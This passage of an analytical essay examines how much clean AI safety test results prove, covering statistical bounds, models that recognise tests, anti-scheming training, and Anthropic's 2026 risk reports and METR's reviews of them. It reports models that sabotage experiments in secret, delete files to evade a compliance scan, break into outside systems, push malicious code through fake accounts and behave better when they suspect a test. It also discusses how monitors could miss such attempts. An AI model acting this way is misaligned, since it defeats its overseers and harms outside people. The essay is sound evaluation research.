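With p = 5.8%, the model would succeed 5.8% of the time if overseers noticed every failure, but 38% of the time if they noticed only one in ten. The same test result could therefore be reassuring under close monitoring but alarming under poor monitoring. This is another reason the reviewers wanted DeepMind to describe its oversight in detail.

### Related prompts and untested conditions

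The rule of three assumes the trials are independent. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 scenarios, each worded ten ways. If the model reacts the same way to every wording of a scenario, the tester has only 30 independent results, and the upper bound rises to about 10%.

In most cases the wordings will be related without being interchangeable. For groups of m trials whose results have correlation ρ, survey statisticians use the approximation

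effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With n = 300, m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is about 55 and the bound is 5.5%. A tester who has seen no failures cannot estimate ρ from the results, because the results are all the same. The tester has to estimate it from other evidence, such as tests of a model that does have the fault.

The trials must also resemble real use. Some of the models fine-tuned on insecure code rarely gave misaligned answers unless a question asked for the answer in a Python format. Testing them on more questions without that format would have measured the low failure rate more precisely but would not have revealed the problem.

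A developer can add a simple allowance for missing conditions. If a share u of real conversations is unlike anything in the tests, and the model might fail in all of them, then

overall failure rate ≤ (1 − u) · 3/n + u.

If u is 2%, the bound is about 3% after 300 clean trials. After a million clean trials it is just over 2%, which allows 200,000 failures in ten million conversations. The bound assumes that every untested conversation fails, which is very pessimistic. A developer may have good reasons to assume a lower rate, but it can't get them from the 300 trials.

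### When a negative finding has enough power

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. In a study meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the tester usually wants to conclude that the model's success rate is below some threshold. Power is then the probability of reaching that conclusion when the capability is in fact absent or rare.

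In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi calculate how many trials this requires. The tester first chooses a threshold for the success rate. If it is 0.1%, about 3,000 trials with no successes give 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. A single success raises the requirement to about 4,700, so a tester who planned for exactly 3,000 would then have too few.

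A developer that tests 20 capabilities and wants 95% confidence in all 20 conclusions together needs about twice as many trials per capability as it would to test one alone. The simplest correction allows each conclusion only a 0.25% chance of error, so the rule of three becomes roughly a rule of six.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose checking the results as they arrive and stopping once there is enough evidence. This requires up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is truly absent. They applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings came from studies that were too small to support the accompanying policy claims, as was the trial of treatments for bleeding veins. This does not show that the models had the capabilities.

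### Failures too rare to test for

Some harms are so severe that even one failure in a million would be too many. According to Barrett and colleagues, engineers typically aim for a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. By the rule of three, a developer would need three billion independent trials without a failure to support that figure by testing alone. In 1993, the computer scientists Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini similarly argued that testing alone could not establish such extreme reliability for safety-critical software in any practical amount of time.

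Engineers in other fields therefore combine testing with evidence from a system's design, construction and use. AI developers have less evidence to combine because nobody designs a model's behaviour line by line. This is a good reason to limit what a model can do and monitor its actions, since developers can test those safeguards separately. Testing the model itself is still useful because it can reveal common failures with little effort.

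Developers can also learn about rare failures before any occur in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes estimating the probability that a model will misbehave on each query, rather than recording only whether it does. A developer can calculate the probability of a specific response directly from the model, even if that response is too unlikely to appear in a small sample.

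They then look at how the highest of these probabilities increases with the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of one in 100,000, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. If this trend continued, the riskiest of a million queries would produce a harmful response one time in a hundred. A tester who sampled one response to each of the first 10,000 queries would probably see no harmful responses and miss the trend.

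The forecast depends on the trend continuing and on the test queries resembling later ones. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast with new evidence. They also discuss searching for queries that make the model misbehave. Such a search can find failures that an ordinary sample would miss, but it does not show how often users will encounter them.

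Forecasting is more promising for a chatbot that occasionally gives dangerous instructions than for a model that schemes. Past conversations contain many requests for dangerous instructions but may contain no opportunity to sabotage a research project. If a model recognises that it is being tested, the measured probabilities may also be lower than those in real use, however carefully the developer extrapolates from them.

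## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models that recognise tests

A model with bad dispositions can produce a clean result if it behaves well whenever it notices it is being tested. Researchers call this ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often remarked that a scenario looked like a test, and it misbehaved less in tests than earlier Claude models had. Anthropic had to work out how much of this good behaviour was due to evaluation awareness.

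### How awareness lowers sensitivity

Suppose a developer tests for deception, and let s₀ be the test's sensitivity when the model does not recognise it. Let a be the chance that a deceptive model recognises the test, and g the chance that recognising it makes the model behave well. The sensitivity is then

s = s₀(1 − ag).

Take the strong test from the first section, with s₀ = 95%, a 5% prior and a 5% false-alarm rate. Bayes' rule gives these results:

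| Chance that a deceptive model spots the test and behaves well because of it (ag) | Sensitivity | Probability of deception after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 0.28% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 5.2% |

At 90%, the strong test is less informative than the weak one in the first section. At 100%, a clean result slightly raises the probability of deception, because the test's sensitivity has fallen below its false-alarm rate.

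A high rate of awareness does not by itself discredit a test. If g is zero, the model behaves as it would have if it hadn't noticed the test, and the test keeps its full sensitivity. Most published figures estimate a, the rate of awareness, while g is much harder to measure.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5's remarks about testing

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an automated auditor, a model that sets up scenarios and plays the other parts in them. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that Sonnet 4.5 called out or refused a suspicious scenario in about 13% of the auditor's transcripts. In one clumsy test of political flattery, the simulated user kept reversing its opinions. Sonnet 4.5 objected that people do not change their minds that way and added, "I think you're testing me".

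Two outside organisations found higher rates in their own scenarios. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for scheming, found unambiguous references to being evaluated in 58% of cases, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. Apollo saw no strategic deception from Sonnet 4.5, while other models deceived in up to 12% of cases on some tasks. But Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes more honest when its reasoning showed high awareness of being evaluated, and Apollo could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the lack of deception.

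AISI also asked the models whether a scenario was a test or real use. Sonnet 4.5 was no better than earlier models at telling the two apart, so the main difference may have been that it said what it had noticed. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier models might have recognised tests and "played along", which would make those models' test results less trustworthy too.

### Suppressing the internal signs

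To estimate how awareness of being tested affects the model's behaviour, Anthropic's researchers chose 14 directions in its internal activity that seemed to represent that awareness. Ten came from a tool that splits the activity into components with recognisable meanings, such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from comparing pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers took the activity produced by a statement that a scenario was fictional and subtracted the activity produced by a statement that it was real. They then repeated the tests while pushing the model's activity against one direction at a time.

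The main test consisted of 100 "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model learns from company emails that a compliance scan will expose its misconduct, and that it can delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction related to testing, the model deleted them.

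| Test | Unaltered model mentioned testing | Misaligned actions, unaltered | Misaligned actions, direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotage of research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Pushing the model equally hard in ten randomly chosen directions produced no misaligned actions on the honeypots, so the increase was not just a result of disturbing the model.

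By the rule of three, no misaligned actions in 100 honeypots would put the true rate below 3%. Suppressing a single direction in the model's activations raised the rate of misaligned actions to 8–9%. The 3% bound was valid only for scenarios that the model could recognise as tests as easily as it recognised these.

Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots, so suppressing the most influential direction removed most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. In the research sabotage test, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%, and nearly all of Sonnet 4.5's improvement remained after suppression. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on evaluation awareness and partly on real improvement. It still judged the model very likely to be "one of the most trustworthy systems yet released", but treated the awareness as an urgent reason to make its tests more realistic.

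The 8–9% figure could be too high as an estimate of what the model would do if it did not recognise the test. It is the worst result from 14 directions, and the intervention may have impaired the model's reasoning. Anthropic also could not rule out that some directions mixed test awareness with ethical behaviour. But the figure could also be too low, because the model may have recognised tests through activity that the researchers did not suppress.

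All of this could happen without the model plotting. Anthropic suggested that noticing a test might remind a model of its ethical principles. That explanation is more reassuring about the model's motives, but it is little reason to release the model if real situations do not provide the same reminder.

Anthropic also had evidence from ordinary use. Its staff used early versions for programming, and an automated monitor that checked about 10% of the model's actions found no more concerning behaviour than in earlier models. In an online discussion, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment*, one participant argued that awareness of being tested could not be the main explanation, because some tests were indistinguishable from real use. Another replied that a scheming model would misbehave only very rarely, so good conduct in those tests was weak evidence. The reply is right about a careful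 schemer, but the evidence from ordinary use still counts against more common faults.

### Training against scheming

In the same month, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI described their attempt to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to scheme. They taught the models to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines a covert action as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. The researchers then tested the models in more than 180 environments unlike those used for training.

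| Model | Covert actions before training | After | Mentioned testing before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The awareness figures come from Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). To find out whether awareness changed behaviour, the researchers edited o3's written reasoning. Removing thoughts about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding such thoughts made them less common. Awareness therefore caused some of the good behaviour, but the researchers could not determine how much of the improvement it explained.

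The published rates limit how much of the improvement stated awareness can explain. After training, o3 mentioned testing in 4.5% of samples. Even if it would otherwise have acted covertly in all of them, that would account for only about a third of its 12.6-point improvement. The same calculation gives about two-thirds for o4-mini. Both estimates assume that the two rates cover the same samples. If awareness explained more than that, the models must have recognised tests without saying so.

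On conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, the training roughly halved deception, from 31.4% to 14.2%, compared with a 30-fold reduction in the invented scenarios. OpenAI measured the two in different ways and did not fully understand the gap, though it named awareness as a possible cause. Another possibility is that falsely claiming to have fixed someone's code, a typical case in the chat data, is a different habit from scheming and responds less to the same training.

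A developer cannot avoid the problem by skipping anti-scheming training. In an experimental OpenAI run that trained a model only for capabilities, the share of samples that mentioned testing rose from 2.0% to 20.6%.

### Recognition without remarks

Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses any recognition that it does not put into words. The count also becomes less informative if the model's written reasoning becomes less candid. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If such a model mentioned tests less often, a developer could not tell whether it had noticed fewer of them. OpenAI researchers who study "metagaming", or reasoning about oversight from outside a scenario's story, warn that it may not stay visible in a model's written reasoning.

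Asking a model whether it is being tested measures its ability to tell, but the question also raises the possibility. A model might answer correctly yet never consider this unprompted. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore examine both models' ability to distinguish tests from real use and their propensity to do so.

A model's internal activity can reveal that it recognises a test, even if its output never mentions one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes simple classifiers that read this activity in six models. For each model, the best classifier scored a random test prompt higher than a random prompt from ordinary use more than 70% of the time. But a classifier may detect a difference in writing style that has no effect on what the model does.

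Anthropic tried to measure whether recognising a test changes how Claude Mythos 5.2 behaves. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the two in November 2026 as one underlying model, with stronger safeguards on Fable. An investigator used interpretability tools to read the model's internal states during audits, and a judge model scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. It apparently had in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the online critic cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not report whether those choices were better or worse, or by how much. The 43% therefore gives no estimate of g.

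A tester can estimate the effect by changing only what the model is told. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one task, but in 7% when a line was added saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the result tentative, but it suggests that g can rise sharply from one release to the next. However, if a model already suspects a test, an extra line may change nothing, and the tester could wrongly conclude that awareness has no effect.

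When a model's awareness of being tested is very high, a tester can decline to draw a conclusion. Anthropic withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on one set of scenarios, which tempted the model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone. In the passage Willison quotes, Anthropic says it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also mentions an outside evaluator that refused for the same reason to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment. Both testers treated a clean result as uninformative, which leaves the prior estimate of the model's safety unchanged.

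### Models that misbehave anyway

Recognising a test is not evidence that a model has bad dispositions. Anthropic pointed out that the scenarios in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test would usually have looked odd to a human reader too. An honest employee who spots a fake phishing email from the security department may also say that it looks like a test.

Many models still misbehave in tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to run an experiment at an AI company after each had objected to it on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret, for example by replacing a file so that the experiment would do nothing. In 12 runs, it said that the scenario might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. There is no sign in this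 small sample that suspecting a test made Gemini behave better.

Ten of the other 11 models never secretly sabotaged the experiment. This does not show that they are safer, because Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce failures and had adapted this one partly to Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only 20 runs per model, finding no secret sabotage is also compatible with a rate of up to 14%.

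Recognising a test can even cause a model to misbehave. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers instead of finding them through research. A model that thinks its environment is not real may also take risks it would otherwise avoid.

In August 2026, AISI reported serious misbehaviour by Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts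 to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The test was sensitive enough to find a severe fault. Newer models behaved better in later testing, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of training or the models' awareness of being tested.

### Tests built from real traffic

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the unreleased model write the next response. They then searched the responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimated how often each known kind occurred. After release, they repeated the measurement on real traffic to check their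 estimates.

The model's awareness of being tested in these replays was close to its level in real use and far below its level in traditional tests. Among kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual sets of difficult prompts. Across all kinds of misbehaviour, the replays' figure was 84%. Most of their estimates fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

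For GPT-5.4, however, the replays were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, largely because many rates hardly changed. Williams and colleagues also predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. Engineers may be able to fix those differences, but this error shows that a test can look realistic to the model and still have poor sensitivity to a particular fault.

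OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra also differ between invented and realistic tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* questions that result because Astra may have recognised the test. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

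As with the training against scheming, the improvement was dramatic in an invented scenario and roughly twofold on realistic tasks. The model's awareness of being tested could produce that pattern, but so could ordinary training, because developers work hardest on failures they have already seen, and the simulation covered a much wider range of behaviour.

Williams and colleagues drew on about 1.3 million conversations, but they excluded business customers and coding agents and simulated only one response at a time. Replayed conversations, like forecasts based on past use, rarely include a chance to sabotage research. Developers still have to invent such situations, and a model may find even carefully written ones suspicious.

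## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and their outside reviews

A developer without a realistic test for sabotage can still argue that sabotage is unlikely. Anthropic does this in its risk reports. It concludes that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, partly because its staff have looked for hidden misbehaviour and found none. Anthropic sets out the steps of its argument, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the reports.

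*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) tried out the format. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the company's revised scaling policy. It covers four kinds of catastrophic risk from all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff use. Its ratings therefore do not decide whether a particular model is released. But Anthropic relied on them to conclude that its development and deployment of AI passed a "societal cost-benefit test", and passing that test is a reason to keep releasing models.

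### From "very low" to "low"

One of the four risks is that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic rated this risk four times in under ten months.

| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
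| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which only staff use | Low |

In April, Anthropic said it would have to make faster progress on safeguards to keep risks low. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the August increase to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a claim-by-claim review of the August report, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic thought its arguments implied a "very low" risk but chose "low" because it had become less certain. The two explanations are compatible, because an unexpected break-in is a good reason to trust such arguments less.

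Anthropic rated the risk in words rather than probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether it doubled or rose tenfold. Anthropic also rated a narrower risk in August, leaving out honest mistakes and sloppy code, whereas in February it had included harm from "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations. The increase would probably look larger if both reports had covered the same risk.

### The August argument

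Anthropic calls a computation inside a model misaligned if it could plausibly influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object. The person might find it unethical, illegal or contrary to Anthropic's published principles for Claude. By this definition, misalignment can exist even if no one can observe it.

The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), makes eight numbered claims. It separates known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists, from unknown misalignment. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, appearing only in conditions so narrow that testers could plausibly miss it. For each kind, Anthropic breaks the risk down as

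risk = P · H · U.

P is the probability that misalignment of that kind occurs, H is the expected harm if it does, and U is the share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic then adds up the risks from the three kinds.

| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? | Expected harm | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
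| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | Not rated | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Not rated separately | Low, after allowing for the chance that it occurs (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Claim 7 is that Anthropic has thought of the important dangers. It lists eight, including a model planting backdoors in code and copying itself to outside computers. Mowshowitz rejects this claim. A developer that prepares for the eight dangers it lists has not shown that it could handle a ninth. He also notes that the Hugging Face break-in mostly did incidental harm, which fits poorly with a list of deliberate schemes. Claim 8 is that the risk from misalignment someone engineered on purpose is low. Mowshowitz points out that this alone rules out an overall rating of "very low", since the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

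Anthropic supports Claim 3 with four arguments. Earlier Claude models showed no severe pervasive misalignment. When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the bad behaviour was obvious. The current models' training was unlikely to produce misalignment that stayed hidden until deployment. Anthropic also found no severe pervasive misalignment in its pre-release assessment of the models' dispositions.

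Anthropic concludes from each argument alone that misalignment is only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but from all four together that it is "very unlikely". Combining evidence this way can be legitimate. If four independent arguments each cut the odds of misalignment by a factor of three, together they would cut the odds by a factor of 81. But Anthropic's four arguments all depend to some extent on its ability to notice misalignment, so a model that could hide its misalignment would weaken them all at once.

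### What rests on Claim 1

Claim 1, which addresses that possibility, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If the claim is true, a misaligned model would probably leave traces in its written reasoning or its actions, so finding none is evidence that the model is sound. Dugald Bell reasoned the same way about the missing traces of an ancient sea. If Claim 1 is false, a misaligned model could produce much the same clean record as a sound one.

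Some invented figures show how much depends on this. Let c be the chance that a misaligned model has strong covert capabilities. Suppose that Anthropic's checks flag 90% of misaligned models without such capabilities. They flag only 5% of those with them, the same as the false-alarm rate for sound models. The sensitivity is then

s = 0.9(1 − c) + 0.05c.

With a 5% prior probability of misalignment, Bayes' rule gives:

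| Chance that a misaligned model has strong covert capabilities (c) | Sensitivity | Probability of misalignment after a clean result | Share of that probability due to covert models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 0.8% | 33% |
| 20% | 73% | 1.5% | 70% |
| 50% | 48% | 2.8% | 90% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% | 100% |

The last column is a problem for Claims 5 and 6, which say that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The misaligned models that pass the checks are mostly the ones that are also best able to evade safeguards. So multiplying a small chance of hidden misalignment by an average chance that safeguards fail understates the risk. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

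The main evidence for Claim 1 is that the models did badly on tests of doing complex reasoning without writing it down, keeping things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and choosing when to misbehave. Like Google DeepMind's evidence that Gemini lacked stealth, these results would mean little if the models had been sandbagging. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that it may have underestimated the models' covert capabilities. Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but will become less so.

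The argument is not simply circular, because a model needs considerable skill to fail every test convincingly, and Anthropic has tested a long series of weaker models. If this skill grows gradually, some earlier model should have been good enough to try hiding its misbehaviour but not good enough to succeed. However, Anthropic also lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation, and such changes would weaken this reassurance.

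Anthropic gave a further reason for doubt when it disclosed that grading during training had put pressure on the models' written reasoning. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. In a review included in the report, Claude shared Mowshowitz's worry that training may have fitted the models to the pre-release assessment, so that they do better on it than they would elsewhere.

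Claim 4, on context-dependent misalignment, has the weakest support. A model that misbehaves only when confident that nobody is testing it counts as context-dependent, however often that happens in real use. So do the fine-tuned models that gave misaligned answers only in a Python format. Anthropic is less confident of Claim 4 than of Claim 3, and Mowshowitz calls the arguments for it "pretty weak" because they mostly appeal to experience. One argument is that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and current models are not capable enough. That may well be true, but it will stop being true if models keep improving.

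For most harm from models used inside the company, Claim 5 relies on a chain of events. A model that wanted to cause a catastrophe would have to try many times, many of its attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would catch at least one, and staff would then stop the rest. If monitors catch each attempt with probability d, the probability that they catch at least one of k attempts is

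1 − (1 − d)ᵏ.

Even if d is only 10%, monitors would catch at least one of 30 attempts 96% of the time. This assumes the attempts are independent, but a blind spot that hides one attempt will probably hide similar ones. Mowshowitz also doubts that an early attempt would stand out from the minor misbehaviour that Anthropic already sees and tolerates.

### A second look at a clean record

In July 2026, Anthropic learned that it had overlooked serious incidents in its own tests. OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, reports three cases in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems.

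That is one incident for every 47,000 transcripts, so a reviewer who read a few thousand at random would probably have found none. Anthropic already had the evidence, but nobody noticed it until another company's failure gave staff a reason to look. Mowshowitz asks a company that expects to catch a misaligned model at least once, "are you sure you would notice?"

The search also missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on an AI agent to do the searching. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The missing set contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026. A more sensitive check of the original 141,000 transcripts would not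 have found this incident, because it was not among them.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training. A simple filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is much better evidence than the first search, partly because the four incidents served as positive controls. But with so few controls, a scan that detected only 47% of such incidents would still have found all four about 5% of the time. All four also occurred in tests from a single supplier, so finding them is weak evidence of how well the scan would detect other kinds of incident.

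In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases. In one kind, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and in another, it worked around a restriction to reach protected data. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe, and they do not contradict the scan's result, which covered only incidents as serious as the first four.

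The four break-ins are stronger evidence about Anthropic's monitoring than about Claude's intentions. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A model may attack what it believes is a practice target without being malicious. But Claim 5 requires someone to notice what a model does, whatever its motives, and nobody noticed these break-ins for months.

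The August report also left out important evidence about one of its two main models. On 4 August, AISI published its report on the cybersecurity exercise in which Mythos 5 had affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when the risk report appeared ten days later, and it published its assessment of them on 23 October. So when Anthropic judged in August that known misalignment would do little harm, it had not fully reviewed that misalignment.

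Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations. In February, during that period, Anthropic counted such filters among its protections and rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". The rating therefore rested partly on a protection that was missing from those conversations, though the gap does not show that anyone misused a model.

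### METR's reviews

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a separate report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, with access to an unredacted copy and other non-public evidence. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Nobody then knew that an early version had broken into an outside system in January. That happened in a test rather than in public use, so METR's premise was still correct. But weeks without a known incident are evidence only against misbehaviour that someone would have noticed in that time.

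METR's May review covered a different part of the February report, on whether models could automate research and development (R&D). Anthropic had rated the resulting catastrophic risk as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* says this rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because models had become too capable for the other tests. METR had access to non-public materials for this review and also used others from an earlier review. It describes the process in an appendix, but its executive summary does not mention any right for Anthropic to redact the text.

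METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also considered only full automation, but a model could speed up AI research dangerously before it could automate all of it.

Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", treating an employee who had given no opinion as evidence of safety. The effect on the numbers is small. Even if all 16 employees had answered "no" and were a random sample, up to 17% of their colleagues might have answered "yes", at the 95% confidence level. With 15 answers, the limit is 18%. The miscount matters more as a sign of how people handle gaps in data.

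METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The lack of reports is another argument from absence, but a fairly strong one, because many people were using Opus 4.6 and some would have had good reason to announce that it could run a whole field of research by itself. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, offer more precise answers and report other measures that would give earlier warning.

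The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), examined the August argument. METR's three reviewers saw only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, none of them to the conclusions.

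Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The "low" rating is weak evidence if Anthropic, using the same methods, would probably have given it even when the risk was high. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

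How long the agreement will hold depends on the reason for it. In February, Anthropic wrote that sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex work and people closely reviewed the models' work. It considered the danger "highly plausible" if models did important technical work with very little oversight. By August, staff were using Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data. If safety depends mainly on limited capability, the old verdict becomes less useful with each more capable model.

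METR had much better access for its November review. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

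The threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress from its pace before AI helped. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic judged in August that it had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than before. In one sign of rapid change, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. METR's two findings are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. But a company that acts only when it is sure it has crossed the threshold would not treat a finding of "plausible" as a warning.

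### Disclosure and independence

Anthropic's best defence is that its reports, like DeepMind's safety case, gave critics explicit claims to examine. METR could object to the survey and Mowshowitz could reject Claim 7 because the reports included both. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the risk reports at first but changed his mind because they disclosed alarming facts that Anthropic could have withheld.

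Preparing for scrutiny also uncovers problems. Anthropic found the missed transcripts because it was collecting material for METR. During the 2025 pilot, METR's questions helped the company notice an internal miscommunication about how its training might make models' written reasoning harder to monitor. METR only had to ask for things that nobody inside the company had checked, which it could do without being fully independent.

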